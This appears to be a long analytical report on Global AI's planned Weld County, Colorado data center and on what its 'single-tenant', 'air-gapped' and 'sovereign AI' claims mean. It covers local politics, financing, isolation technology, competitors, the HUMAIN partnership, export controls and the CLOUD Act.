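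Greeley acted first, when its council approved a preliminary agreement on 8 September, the day before the county's vote. The agreement could bring the property into the city by the end of March 2028, but it depends on Greeley also annexing Great Western Industrial Park, and Windsor has asked for that annexation to be reconsidered. Global AI's access to Greeley's water therefore depended on the annexation of land owned by Broe, which was fighting the data center. If that annexation failed, Global AI could still turn to Windsor, but it would have less bargaining power with only one city left.

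In October, opponents of some of the Greeley council's decisions were trying to recall four of its members (Heltzell, 2026, *Citizen-led petitions target Weld, Greeley actions*). New members might view the agreement differently.

Annexation by Greeley would also shift decisions on later phases from the county to the city council, because county land-use rules apply only outside city limits.

### Noise and jobs

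Foster told the commissioners that the data center would run at about 65 decibels, except when it needed its generators in an emergency. Wilson compares this with about 100 decibels at a rock concert, which is more than 3,000 times as intense because the decibel scale is logarithmic. Neighbors may still find the quieter sound hard to bear if it never stops.

Where and how the 65 decibels are measured matters more. Sound from a compact source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so 65 at the cooling fans could be faint at the edge of a 438-acre property. Ordinary noise limits use the dBA scale, which gives little weight to low-pitched sounds because people hear them less well, while the dBC scale counts a low hum almost in full. Weld County set a separate limit for data centers of 65 dBC at the property line. If Foster's figure was in dBA, the same noise would usually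 measure higher in dBC and could exceed 65 close to the machines, though perhaps not at the property line.

The dBC limit is a reasonable response to residents who feared low-frequency noise, including one who worried about its effects on the human body. The permit also requires the company to keep noise to the levels already established around the site. If the surroundings are quieter than 65 decibels, as is likely near a vacant factory, this requirement is stricter.

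Global AI estimates that the project will bring about 1,500 construction jobs and 200 long-term ones. The long-term jobs would nearly replace the 210 lost when Carestream closed. It is unclear whether the estimate applies to the first phase or to a much larger site. Data centers generally employ few people for their size, because most of the money goes into machines that need little attention. James expected fewer jobs than Kodak had provided.

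### Petitions, a lawsuit and a $62 million purchase

Within three weeks of the approval, an opposition group called Protect Our Water and Energy Resources (POWER) began collecting signatures for two measures, according to Woodruff's *Weld County Citizens Collecting Signatures to Block Data Center* (2026). One would put the commissioners' approval to a referendum. The other would bar the county from issuing an occupancy permit, the final permission to use a finished building, to any data center that voters had not approved.

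Within 45 days, each measure needed 9,103 valid signatures, equal to 5 percent of the ballots cast in the county at the previous general election. If enough were valid, the commissioners would have to call a special election within 60 days. By 19 October the petitioners had turned in tens of thousands of signatures, according to Heltzell. If the total was 20,000, the low end of that range, and was split evenly between the two petitions, both would fail if more than 9 percent of the signatures on each were invalid.

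It is unclear what happened next. No report gives the number of valid signatures, an election date or a decision to reject the petitions.

The referendum is the more immediate threat to Global AI, since it could take away the land-use permit. The referendum may also be easier to challenge in court, because many states let voters overturn laws but not administrative decisions about a single property. The occupancy measure would be worse for a lender if it passed late, because Global AI could already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a hall it would then be unable to open.

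Global AI might argue that it is protected from such a change. Weld County's *Site Specific Notice* (2026) for another project states that approving a permit of the same type creates a "vested property right" for three years. A vested right generally protects a developer from rules that a government adopts after approving the project. The courts would have to decide whether it would also protect Global AI from a vote of the county's residents.

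Matt Cheroutes, POWER's campaign manager, said that residents had spoken out at meeting after meeting and that their concerns had gone unheard. "The commissioners had their vote," he said. "Now it's the people's turn." The commissioners could fairly reply that they are elected, heard the public for a day and attached conditions to the permit.

In October the owner of the neighboring industrial park, evidently Broe, sued the commissioners. The owner claims they manipulated county rules, ignored construction violations and improperly helped the developer win approval (Dunn, 2026, *Landowner alleges Weld County commissioners bent rules for data center project*).

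The public record gives the first two claims mixed support at best. The April rules were stricter for Global AI's zone than the earlier draft, which makes it less likely that they were written to favor the company. County inspectors cited the violations, but the commissioners approved the permit a few weeks after the company stopped contesting them. The claim of improper help is harder to judge because it depends on what county officials and the company said to each other in private.

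Companies associated with Global AI then paid its opponent, Broe, $62 million for 431 acres near the site, according to Heltzell (2026), in *GlobalAI buys Windsor land for $62M as Broe ends data-center opposition*. That is about $144,000 an acre, four times what Global AI had paid per acre for the original property. The new land may be worth more, particularly if it is zoned for homes. But Broe was also in a strong position to ask for a high price, because it was suing over the permit and owned land that the Greeley annexation depended on.

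The lawsuit has probably ended or soon will, since the company has given up its opposition and has little reason to keep suing, but no report confirms that a court has dismissed it. The purchase does not stop the petitions, which belong to the voters who signed them, but the opponents may have lost their richest ally just as they faced a possible election campaign.

### Whether the loan pays for Colorado

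No source connects the $441 million loan to Weld County. The loan announcement doesn't name the site, and neither Wilson nor Woodruff mentions the loan in reporting on the project.

The loan may be connected to the Colorado data center, which was the company's main known construction project in August 2026. At the industry executives' price of $50 million a megawatt, a first phase with 22 to 27.5 megawatts of computers would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion. The $441 million loan would cover about 32% to 40% of that.

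The loan's timing suggests otherwise, because when it closed, the Colorado project had no land-use permit and the county had just cited it for unpermitted work. A cautious bank would probably not have let the company spend much there before the permit was granted, though it could have agreed to release money in stages afterward. Global AI could also spend the money at Endicott or at the three other data centers that Wilson reports it has "under contract", though one of those may be the Colorado site.

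A separate company, GlobalAI (Colorado), LLC, applied for the county permit. Property records could help show whether the financing is connected to the Colorado site. If J.P. Morgan and the other lenders took a mortgage on the land, they would normally record it with the Weld County clerk, where anyone can look it up. Finding no mortgage would not rule out a connection, because the lenders might have a claim only on the machines and the customer contracts.

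## What single-tenant and air-gapped mean

Global AI is selling computers that are both single-tenant and air-gapped. Single-tenant means that only one customer uses the machines, and air-gapped means that they are isolated from outside networks. A data center can have one without the other. Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI chips, gives each customer a separate cluster, which the customer reaches over a network. Google Cloud sells an air-gapped system that can serve one tenant or several.

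### From one server to a whole building

Several customers share an ordinary cloud server, and software keeps their programs apart. A flaw in that software could let one customer read another's data. Renting the whole server removes this risk, but the customer may still share storage and network equipment with others.

A customer with its own hall can have separate storage, network equipment and locks, but it still shares the building's power supply, cooling and entrance. If a customer has the whole building, no other customer has a reason to enter, and work done for one tenant cannot interrupt another. Issa told theCUBE that some of Global AI's customers insist on having a whole building.

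The levels that Global AI's contracts specify are not public. In Endicott, one customer may have the whole data center, or several may have separate halls or racks.

Some providers use a looser standard. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reserves each of its dedicated sites, called AI Factories, for a single customer or its "designated trusted community" (AWS, 2025). A group of government agencies could presumably share one.

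A single tenant can have millions of users. If an AI developer rents a building and runs a public chatbot there, the building is single-tenant, but it cannot be air-gapped because users' requests reach it over the internet.

### The official definition of an air gap

The US government committee that sets security rules for national security systems defines an air gap in its glossary, CNSS (2015). Two systems have an air gap between them if they meet two conditions:

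- They have no physical connection.
- Data moves between them only by hand, under human control.

The definition comes from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), which gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to another. Taken literally, the first condition does not cover Wi-Fi. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly", made in a 2022 discussion among the people who write security rules for website certificates.

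Companies often use "air-gapped" loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists logical and cloud air gaps alongside physical ones, but describes the first two as less secure. Mattermost's *What Is an Air-Gapped Network?* reserves the term for a network with no gateway at all, and classes a network with even one tightly controlled gateway as isolated.

Buyers can confuse an air gap with other products. AII's *Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026) warns that a customer asking for "sovereign compute" might want an air-gapped building or only encrypted storage and its own keys.

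| Term | Meaning | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Private cloud | Cloud software that serves one organization | It can be connected to the internet |
| Colocation | Space and power in someone else's building, for machines the customer owns | Other customers usually share the building, and the machines are usually online |
| Encryption | Scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it | It protects stored and transmitted data, but a computer normally has to unscramble data to work on it |
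| Confidential computing | Chips that shield data from the machine's operator even while a program is using it | It is designed for shared, connected machines |

Global AI does not offer colocation, because it buys the machines itself. Issa also says "we're not a cloud", but this does not show whether his data centers are air-gapped, because a cloud can be air-gapped too. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* describes Google's isolated system as a managed cloud that works without any connection to Google.

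### How data and updates cross the gap

Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains how to get software into Google's isolated system. Staff download the software on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive and carry the drive inside. They then compute a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compare it with the one Google supplies. If the codes match, the file almost certainly did not change on the way. Staff also need to bring the manuals, since they cannot look anything up online.

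The computer that fetches the files also needs protection, because a laptop that goes online between visits could pick up malicious software and carry it across the air gap. For a smaller version of the system, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* requires a laptop that meets set specifications.

Customers' data can go in the same way. For a single delivery, moving drives by van could be faster than using a network. A petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of research data would take at least nine days to send over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but it fits on 50 drives of 20 terabytes each.

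Results also come out on drives, usually after someone has checked that they contain nothing they shouldn't. A finished model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a small portable drive.

An air gap therefore suits training much better than inference. A company can deliver its training data once and collect the model months later. But employees who use the model every day cannot wait for someone to carry each question in and each answer out, so they must either work on site or have the isolated network extended to their desks.

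### Keys, maintenance and entry

An air gap does not stop people inside it from reading the data. Whether they can read it depends partly on who holds the encryption keys. Google Cloud says its isolated system lets customers manage their own keys and supports hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. Core42's *Signature Private Cloud*, a service in the United Arab Emirates, keeps the keys on site and lets in only vetted staff.

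Global AI has not disclosed who holds its customers' encryption keys. Who holds them also affects how soon its lenders could reuse seized machines. If the customer holds the only keys, destroying them makes the data unreadable much faster than wiping thousands of drives would.

Someone also has to replace failed parts and monitor the cooling. AWS runs its AI Factories itself, and Google's system can be run by Google or by a local partner. Global AI operates its own data centers, and in its March release it promises "complete physical and operational separation across the entire stack". If that is literally true, each site needs its own staff around the clock, because a central control room would need a connection to every site. Global AI might instead connect only the cooling and power equipment, which many data centers keep on a separate network. An attacker who reached that network could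 not read a customer's files but might be able to shut the machines down by stopping the cooling pumps.

### The link to the customer's hub

Global AI's descriptions of its isolation are hard to reconcile. In December 2025, the company promised an "off-premises, air-gapped architecture" that is "fully isolated". Two months later, Issa told theCUBE's interviewer that the company's data centers were not networked together, but that customers with two sites are "going to connect them at their hub."

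The interviewer had also called Global AI "a trusted node" in the customer's network, and Issa had replied, "Exactly."

An air-gapped data center can have a link to its customer if everything at the other end is isolated too. Suppose a defense ministry has a network with no connection to the internet or to its ordinary offices. If it runs a line from that network to a Global AI data center, the data center becomes part of the isolated network, and both are air-gapped. If the ministry instead connects the data center to the network its staff use for email, the air gap is lost, because there is a path from the internet to the machines, no matter how many firewalls are on it.

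| Connection at the hub | Is there an air gap? |
|---|---|
| None, and staff carry drives | Yes, around the data center |
| A line to a network that is itself isolated | Yes, around the whole network |
| A device that lets data through in one direction only | Not by the CNSS definition, though it can block either intrusion or theft |
| A line to an ordinary company network behind a firewall | No, it is a private network |

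Even a line to an isolated network may break the air gap if it runs through a telephone company's equipment, depending on how strictly the customer interprets the definition. Encryption can hide the contents, but the equipment is still a physical connection to the outside.

Most of Issa's customers probably want the private network. He expects them to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across a company's systems, and an agent cannot update a sales database it has no connection to. In saying that network delay matters little for inference, he also assumes that users reach the machines over a network. When he explained what Global AI does, he talked about air-gapping a customer's computers "from anybody else", which suggests he means separating them from other customers and the public, but not from the customer.

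This reading is based on a casual interview, and "trusted node" was the interviewer's phrase. Some customers may have a true air gap. Issa also said the sites were "not connected yet", so the links may still have been only a plan in February.

Google uses "air-gapped" just as loosely. Google Cloud's *Interconnect overview* explains how to run a physical cable between a customer's network and the isolated system, and calls the result a "secure air-gapped connection". This contradicts the CNSS definition unless the customer's network is also isolated. *Google Distributed Cloud brings public-cloud-like networking to air-gapped environments* (Yitayew and Bai, February 2026) announced better controls for traffic leaving the system for other networks.

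Core42 avoids the problem by selling three grades of service. Its air-gapped grade has no outside connections and is for top-secret work. Its "restricted" grade allows tightly controlled connections and is for secret data. The third grade is connected. A Global AI data center linked to a customer's ordinary network would be restricted at best.

The wording could matter to J.P. Morgan and the other lenders, because a customer promised an air gap but given a private network might claim a breach of contract if it wants to leave. The claim would be weak if the customer had asked for the network connection.

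### Issa's argument that models cannot unlearn

Issa's case for having Global AI build dedicated data centers rests on four premises:

1. A language model keeps the secrets it learns in training.
2. Nobody can remove them afterward.
3. Using a shared cloud exposes a company to this.
4. Suitable data centers are too complex and expensive for most companies to build themselves.

The first premise is partly true. Researchers test a model's memory by giving it the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. They have recovered long stretches of well-known books this way. A model is much more likely to memorize text that appears many times in its training data than a document that appears once, so it might never reproduce a trade secret from a single laboratory report. It could still learn the general idea and, for example, steer a rival's chemists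 toward a promising kind of molecule, which would be harder to detect than copying.

Issa contrasts the second premise with ordinary cloud storage, where "you have the right to be forgotten". A cloud provider can delete a file, but training spreads what a model learns across billions of weights, so there is no file to delete. The dependable way to remove a secret is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the material. These methods often hide knowledge without erasing it, and researchers have recovered supposedly removed facts with a little more training.

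Issa's "near impossible" is therefore a fair description of removing a secret from another company's model, but it is too strong for a company that controls its own model. Such a company can keep the original model, train a copy on its secrets and delete the copy if something goes wrong. It can also keep the secrets out of the weights by storing them in a database that the model searches, and then remove a secret by deleting its record.

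The first two premises also create a problem inside a dedicated data center. If a drug company trains one model on all its files, an employee in marketing might get it to reveal results that only the research department should see. An air gap doesn't prevent this, so the company has to control who uses the model or train separate models for separate departments.

The third premise is true only if renting a shared computer also lets the provider train on the customer's data. Cisco's *What is sovereign AI* partly supports Issa, saying that providers of global models often use customers' data to improve them, under their terms of service. But those terms vary. Many consumer chatbot providers train on conversations unless the user opts out, while the large cloud companies' business contracts generally rule out training on a customer's data without permission. AWS markets its AI services as designed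 to give customers control over their data, but a careful customer would check the contract for how long the provider keeps requests and whether staff may look at them.

Global AI's sales pitch blurs the same distinction. Michael Jeter, its head of sales, warned in the March release that "public LLMs risk diluting differentiation" and offered the company's infrastructure as the answer. But a business can avoid public models and still rent its computers from an ordinary cloud.

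The fourth premise is the most convincing, given how much help Global AI needed from Nvidia and Supermicro. But it only shows that most companies need a supplier, which could be one of Global AI's competitors.

The premises give companies good reason to control who trains on their data, but less reason to insist on single tenancy, which mainly protects against flaws in the software that separates customers. An air gap makes sense mostly for organizations that expect a skilled and determined attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service.

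### Isolated services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Google delivers its air-gapped system as finished racks. Four are enough for a working system, and prices for an evaluation setup start at $300,000 a month. Google says it cannot shut the system down remotely, DataCentreNews UK reports. That protects customers better than a contractual promise would, because it doesn't depend on Google's goodwill.

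Google can also supply its own Gemini models, which run inside the isolated system, and this may be its biggest advantage over Global AI. Anyone can copy an openly published model, but a company that keeps its weights secret has to agree before its model is installed on someone else's premises. Global AI is not known to have such an agreement, so its customers may have to bring an open model or train their own, which would not be a problem for a customer that develops AI models itself.

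Microsoft offers software for customer-owned hardware and says it can run connected, intermittently connected or fully disconnected. In February, the company added support for larger AI models, along with a local version of its office programs (Microsoft, 2026). The Computer Weekly opinion piece *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t* argued a month after the launch that the product was far from ready and that large installations could not be truly disconnected. Microsoft may have fixed some of this since.

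Amazon's AI Factories offer the hardware closest to Global AI's, including Nvidia chips and fast storage. AWS promises "complete separation" but also integration with its wider services, which raises the same question as Issa's hub.

| Service | Building and power | Who runs the machines | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Usually the customer's | Google or a partner | None needed, but customers can add a cable to their own network |
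| AWS AI Factories | The customer's | AWS | Integrated with other AWS services |
| Microsoft Azure Local | The customer's | The customer | Continuous, occasional or none |
| Global AI | Global AI's | Global AI | Described as air-gapped, with links at the customer's hub |

Global AI differs from all three mainly in providing the building and the electricity. That is valuable when power is scarce, and a customer without a spare 20 megawatts cannot use Amazon's offer at the same scale.

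StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* reports that Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, will host Google's system and its Gemini models for customers, either connected or air-gapped. A company that wants an isolated model in someone else's building can therefore get one without Global AI, though it probably couldn't get tens of megawatts of computers to itself.

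### Which threats remain

Isolation works best against attackers who depend on a network. A thief abroad cannot use a stolen password to log in to an air-gapped system or copy a model's weights from it. Single tenancy removes the danger from other customers on the same machines.

Neither single tenancy nor an air gap protects against dishonest employees, whether Global AI's or the customer's, who have a reason to be in the building. If a finished model fits on a pocket-sized drive, searching people at the door may matter as much as any firewall. Issa said in February that Global AI was hiring 20 to 40 people a month. Each one with access to a customer's machines needs vetting.

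Attackers can also get in through suppliers. A checksum shows that an update is the one the supplier published, but it will still match if an attacker tampered with the software before publication, and staff will then carry the malicious update into the air-gapped system. Someone could also alter the hardware before delivery. Global AI depends on Nvidia and Supermicro for machines that few people understand, so it would struggle to check everything they send.

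An air gap can make some problems worse. Security fixes arrive later because someone has to carry them in, so known flaws stay unpatched longer. Outside experts cannot log in to help during a failure.

Google evidently does not consider an air gap enough security. It writes in its security paper on the isolated system that network location is "no longer a core component" of a company's security, and the system checks every user, device and program even though all are already inside it.

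### Certification

Customers cannot easily test any of this themselves, so they often rely on outside auditors. Two common forms of evidence are a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's security controls, and an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how it manages security risks. Governments have their own schemes for sensitive work. According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, the air-gapped system has US Defense Department accreditation up to Impact Level 6, which covers information classified as secret. According to the same page, S3NS, a company owned by the French defense group Thales, runs a Google-based cloud that meets SecNumCloud, the French government's security standard.

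No independent certification or security audit of Global AI is publicly known. In March, Global AI called its infrastructure "secure, compliant, and sovereign" but did not name a standard it complies with.

Global AI may have passed security audits without announcing them. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, and large companies rarely sign contracts of this size without inspecting a supplier's security. But companies that hold a certificate usually advertise it, and Global AI sells mainly on security. Its Endicott data center has been fully equipped only since March 2026, which may be too recent for some audits, since the more demanding kind of SOC 2 report covers several months of operation.

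## What the label sovereign AI hyperscaler claims

The word "sovereign" has no agreed meaning in AI, so Global AI can apply it to its data centers without meeting a set standard. Some people use it for a country that builds its own AI, and others use it for a business that keeps its data away from the big cloud companies. "Hyperscaler" has a clearer meaning, so that part of the label is easier to check.

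### Three definitions and five questions

Nvidia describes sovereign AI as a nation's capability to produce AI "using its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Taken literally, that excludes a private bank and a country that rents its computers abroad. The definition does not require a country to make its own chips, which benefits Nvidia because it sells them. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that sovereign AI accounts for about $30 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 14 percent.

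The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty more loosely. Under this definition, an economy is sovereign if it can shape, deploy and govern AI according to its own values and keep control, through a mix of local investment and trusted foreign partners. A country could therefore rent computers abroad and still qualify as sovereign, as long as it could enforce its terms.

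Mistral (2026), the French AI developer, says sovereign AI "keeps data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". This definition is the closest to Global AI's use of "sovereign" because the customer can be a company. It also suits Mistral, which sells models that customers can run on their own machines.

The definitions disagree about how many of these questions need a domestic answer:

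- Where do the computers stand?
- Who owns them?
- Who runs them?
- Whose law reaches them?
- Who supplies the chips and models?

The computers in Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud are in Europe and only staff who live in the EU run them, but Amazon owns the whole operation through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the service gives customers less protection from US law than a cloud owned by a European partner.

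Global AI's infrastructure is almost entirely American. Its known sites are in New York and Colorado, it owns and runs the machines, and US law applies to both. The chips are Nvidia's, though the Forum notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90 percent of advanced GPUs. Customers control their data and how they use the machines, and they may also control the encryption keys and choose the model.

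### What sovereignty can mean for a company

A state makes the law on its own territory. It can pass a statute to protect its data, sign a treaty or refuse a foreign court's demand. A company's control over its data rests on contracts and property rights, which courts interpret and legislatures can change.

A company can still become less dependent on a particular supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that some American firms now sell this kind of sovereignty to other businesses, as protection against a provider that might withhold its technology. Their example of such a provider is Anthropic, which refused to let the US military use its models for certain purposes. The dispute helped the sellers' argument because any customer could imagine losing a model it relied on.

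A business that runs its own copy of an open model in a Global AI data center doesn't have that problem, because the developer cannot take the copy back. But it depends on Global AI for the building, electricity, machines and staff. Moving would be hard, since few other companies could offer tens of megawatts of liquid-cooled computers.

### The partnership with HUMAIN

Global AI's only named partner backed by a foreign state is HUMAIN, the Saudi AI company. HUMAIN (2025) announced the partnership on 19 November 2025 at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington. The two companies planned a large campus in the United States with Nvidia GB300 chips for training and inference. The campus was meant to serve businesses, public bodies and AI developers, so HUMAIN may have intended to sell some of the capacity to others.

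The announcement omitted the campus's location, size, price and opening date, and how the partners would divide the cost. Two weeks later Global AI went further, writing that the companies "are building" the campus. Issa said the partnership would produce AI systems that HUMAIN could "fully trust, operate, and own within various jurisdictions". If HUMAIN will own the machines, the arrangement differs from Global AI's usual rentals.

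HUMAIN had political as well as technical reasons to build in the United States. Middle East AI News described the partnership as HUMAIN's second agreement to build there, after a $10 billion joint venture with the chipmaker AMD, and linked the partnership to a Saudi commitment to invest $1 trillion in the US economy. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said that US capacity would give the partners "a strategic foothold".

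A year later, no public source gives a location for the campus, and no known document connects HUMAIN with Weld County. The county is the obvious candidate because Global AI's purchase there became public less than three weeks after the company's own release about HUMAIN. But the campus could equally be at one of the other locations Global AI has under contract, or still only a plan. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists eight of HUMAIN's technology partners, including Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft but not Global AI, though the list is only a selection.

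Since the announcement, HUMAIN has turned to outside investment. Saudi Arabia's state-owned Public Investment Fund set it up in May 2025 and paid for most of its early growth. In September 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Amin was assembling a team to prepare for a stock market listing. He had earlier said he aimed to list in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. HUMAIN was also looking to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centers in the kingdom. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the Public Investment Fund wanted its companies to rely less on state money.

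HUMAIN's largest new investor so far is Aramco, the state-controlled national oil company. According to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), Aramco now owns 49 percent of HUMAIN, and the Public Investment Fund, also state-controlled, owns 51 percent. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. At the industry executives' price of $50 million a megawatt, that would pay for about 52 megawatts, but HUMAIN aims for 3 gigawatts by 2030.

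An American campus would have to compete for that money with projects in Saudi Arabia. Amin told Hancock that HUMAIN's planned venture fund, of $10 billion or more, will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the country. HUMAIN is trying to bring computing to Saudi Arabia, so it may be slow to build in the United States. If part of Global AI's $6.2 billion in contracts is with HUMAIN, the lenders have reason to ask how firmly HUMAIN has committed.

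### Export rules and chips that stay in America

The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips, so Nvidia may need a license to ship one to Riyadh. But a Saudi company can use a chip in New York without anyone exporting it. Showing a foreign engineer controlled technical designs can count as an export even inside the United States, but letting the engineer run programs on a chip normally does not.

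Saudi Arabia has more to gain from this than the United Arab Emirates. On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licenses for AI chip exports to the Emirati government and approved companies, including the AI group G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Hancock reports that Saudi Arabia did not have the same status in September, and that G42's exemption lasts only until 2027.

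The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, addresses companies that use restricted chips over a network instead of importing them. It requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

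The remote-access rule does not appear to cover HUMAIN's use of a Global AI data center in Colorado or New York, because the data center would not be overseas and Saudi Arabia is not under a US arms embargo.

HUMAIN probably still needs licenses for the same chips at its data centers in Saudi Arabia. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule restores license requirements for three groups of countries, including D:4. Saudi Arabia has long been in D:4, which covers countries that the United States monitors because of concerns about missile technology. The partners' announcement also mentioned building "globally", and the export rules would apply to any site they opened outside the United States.

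The finished model is easier to move than the chips. The new rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of chips and of the most advanced closed models' weights. Without it, HUMAIN could probably train a model in the United States and take the weights home on a drive, although other controls, such as those on weapons work, might still apply.

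The Bureau is accepting comments on the new rule until mid-January 2027 and may revise it. Saudi Arabia might also win the treatment that the Emirates received. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington. If HUMAIN succeeds, it will have less need for a campus in America, and Global AI may lose one of its advantages as a partner.

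### The CLOUD Act and the air gap

Foreign customers of American cloud companies often worry about the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 during a dispute in which Microsoft argued that a US warrant could not reach emails it stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, even if it keeps the data abroad.

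Under the Act, investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of someone's messages. A judge grants one only if there is probable cause to believe the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A provider can also challenge some orders that would force it to break another country's law, if that country has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act.

The Act currently changes little for Global AI because all the company's known sites are in the United States, where judges could authorize searches long before 2018. It would matter more if the company opened a data center in, say, Germany, because a US order could still reach data stored there.

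An air gap does not cancel a legal order either, because the order goes to a person or company, not a network. If a court orders Global AI to produce a customer's files, an employee can copy them on site. The Act arguably does not cover a data center that receives everything on drives, since it applies to storage and processing offered to the public through an electronic communications system. But this would make little difference in Endicott, where investigators could get an ordinary search warrant for the building.

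Isolation does make it harder for a provider to hand over a customer's data secretly. An ordinary cloud provider can copy a customer's files from its own offices, and a court can forbid it to tell the customer. Copying files in a single-tenant building is harder to hide if the customer has its own guards at the door.

Encryption can matter more than isolation. If only the customer has the keys, Global AI can hand over stored files only in encrypted form, and investigators have to go to the customer. An American bank would then have to obey the order or fight it in court, while a foreign ministry might simply refuse.

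Washington could also order Global AI to stop serving a customer, for example through sanctions. Meinhardt and colleagues write that governments use disconnected clouds partly to protect themselves from such "kill switches". This protection works when the machines are in a ministry's own building. In Endicott, Global AI controls the building and its electricity, so the customer could lose access to the machines however well isolated they are.

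Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the risk exists. Global AI is not known to have promised its customers anything similar.

### A bank, a Saudi company and a European ministry

The label means something different for each kind of customer. The three customers below are examples and not known clients, although the second resembles HUMAIN.

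| | US bank in Endicott | Saudi state-backed company in a US center | European ministry in Endicott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Home country | Abroad | Abroad |
| Owner of the machines | Global AI | Global AI, unless the customer buys them | Global AI |
| Operator | Global AI | Global AI, perhaps with the customer's staff | Global AI |
| Law | US | US law for the site, Saudi law for the company | US law for the site, EU and national law for the ministry |
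| Chips and models | Nvidia chips, model of the bank's choice | Nvidia chips, probably its own model | Nvidia chips, perhaps a European open model |

The bank has the fewest legal worries, because it is already subject to US courts and regulators. It gains privacy from other customers and from the large cloud companies. Its AI is largely sovereign in Mistral's sense, except that Global AI runs the machines. Nvidia's sense of the word does not apply, because the bank is not a nation.

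The Saudi company gets chips without waiting for an export license, but it accepts US law and depends on the US government's goodwill. It can limit the risk by using the American site only for training, regularly sending a copy of the weights home, and keeping copies of anything else important outside the United States. If it lost access, it would lose the machines and some recent work but still have a usable model.

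The European ministry has the weakest case. Meinhardt and colleagues report that European governments are increasingly willing to replace American clouds with local ones, partly because they fear foreign surveillance and political pressure. Renting in Endicott would move the ministry's data into the United States, the country whose surveillance and pressure it wants to avoid. EU privacy law also restricts sending personal data abroad. The ministry could instead use a European provider such as OVHcloud, which the European Central Bank chose for its digital euro project. If no European site had enough power, the ministry might still rent in Endicott to train a model on public documents, but that work would hardly need an air gap.

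### Hosting abroad and digital embassies

The World Economic Forum argues that a country can keep control of data it stores abroad by setting up a digital embassy. A digital embassy is a secure computing space in a host country where the guest country's law governs the data. Estonia pioneered the idea after large cyberattacks in 2007 showed how much it relied on its digital services. In 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to store copies of essential government records there. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

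A host can also offer this protection through its own legislation. Bahrain allows foreign law to apply in designated cloud data centers. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with three kinds of site:

- **Private hubs** operate only under the guest country's law.
- **Extended hubs** let an operator or its users keep some of their work under the guest country's law.
- **Virtual hubs** are shared facilities where a foreign state has legal authority over its own workloads.

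Physical safety is a good reason to host abroad. Hancock reports that in March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and Amazon had to move customers' work to other regions. A Gulf government with a second set of machines in Colorado could keep working through such an attack.

A country short of land, electricity or money can also rent capacity abroad sooner than it can build its own. The Forum adds that renting as demand grows makes a government less likely to pay for a large data center that sits half empty.

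But the guest depends on the host's politics for as long as the arrangement lasts. The Forum warns of sanctions, armed conflict and diplomatic disputes, and of hosts that serve their own users first when computing power runs short. The guest also pays for jobs and expertise in another country. If the link between the two countries fails, the guest may be unable to reach its data, even if the data is safe.

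Estonia's success is weak evidence for hosting a country's main AI computers abroad. Estonia can lose its copies in Luxembourg and carry on as long as the originals are at home, but a country that trained and ran all its AI in Colorado would have nothing to fall back on. The Forum's examples also mostly involve data storage, which takes much less power and hardware than training large models.

Global AI cannot create a digital embassy by contract, because a company cannot exempt its building from US law. An exemption would take an agreement between the US government and the customer's government, or an act of Congress, and neither is known to exist for any Global AI site. A foreign ministry could claim some immunity in US courts as part of a foreign state, but a judge would have to accept the claim.

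### How much sovereign AI depends on American companies

Customers who accept foreign suppliers are not unusual. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, tracks 185 projects worldwide. To qualify, a project must have government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data.

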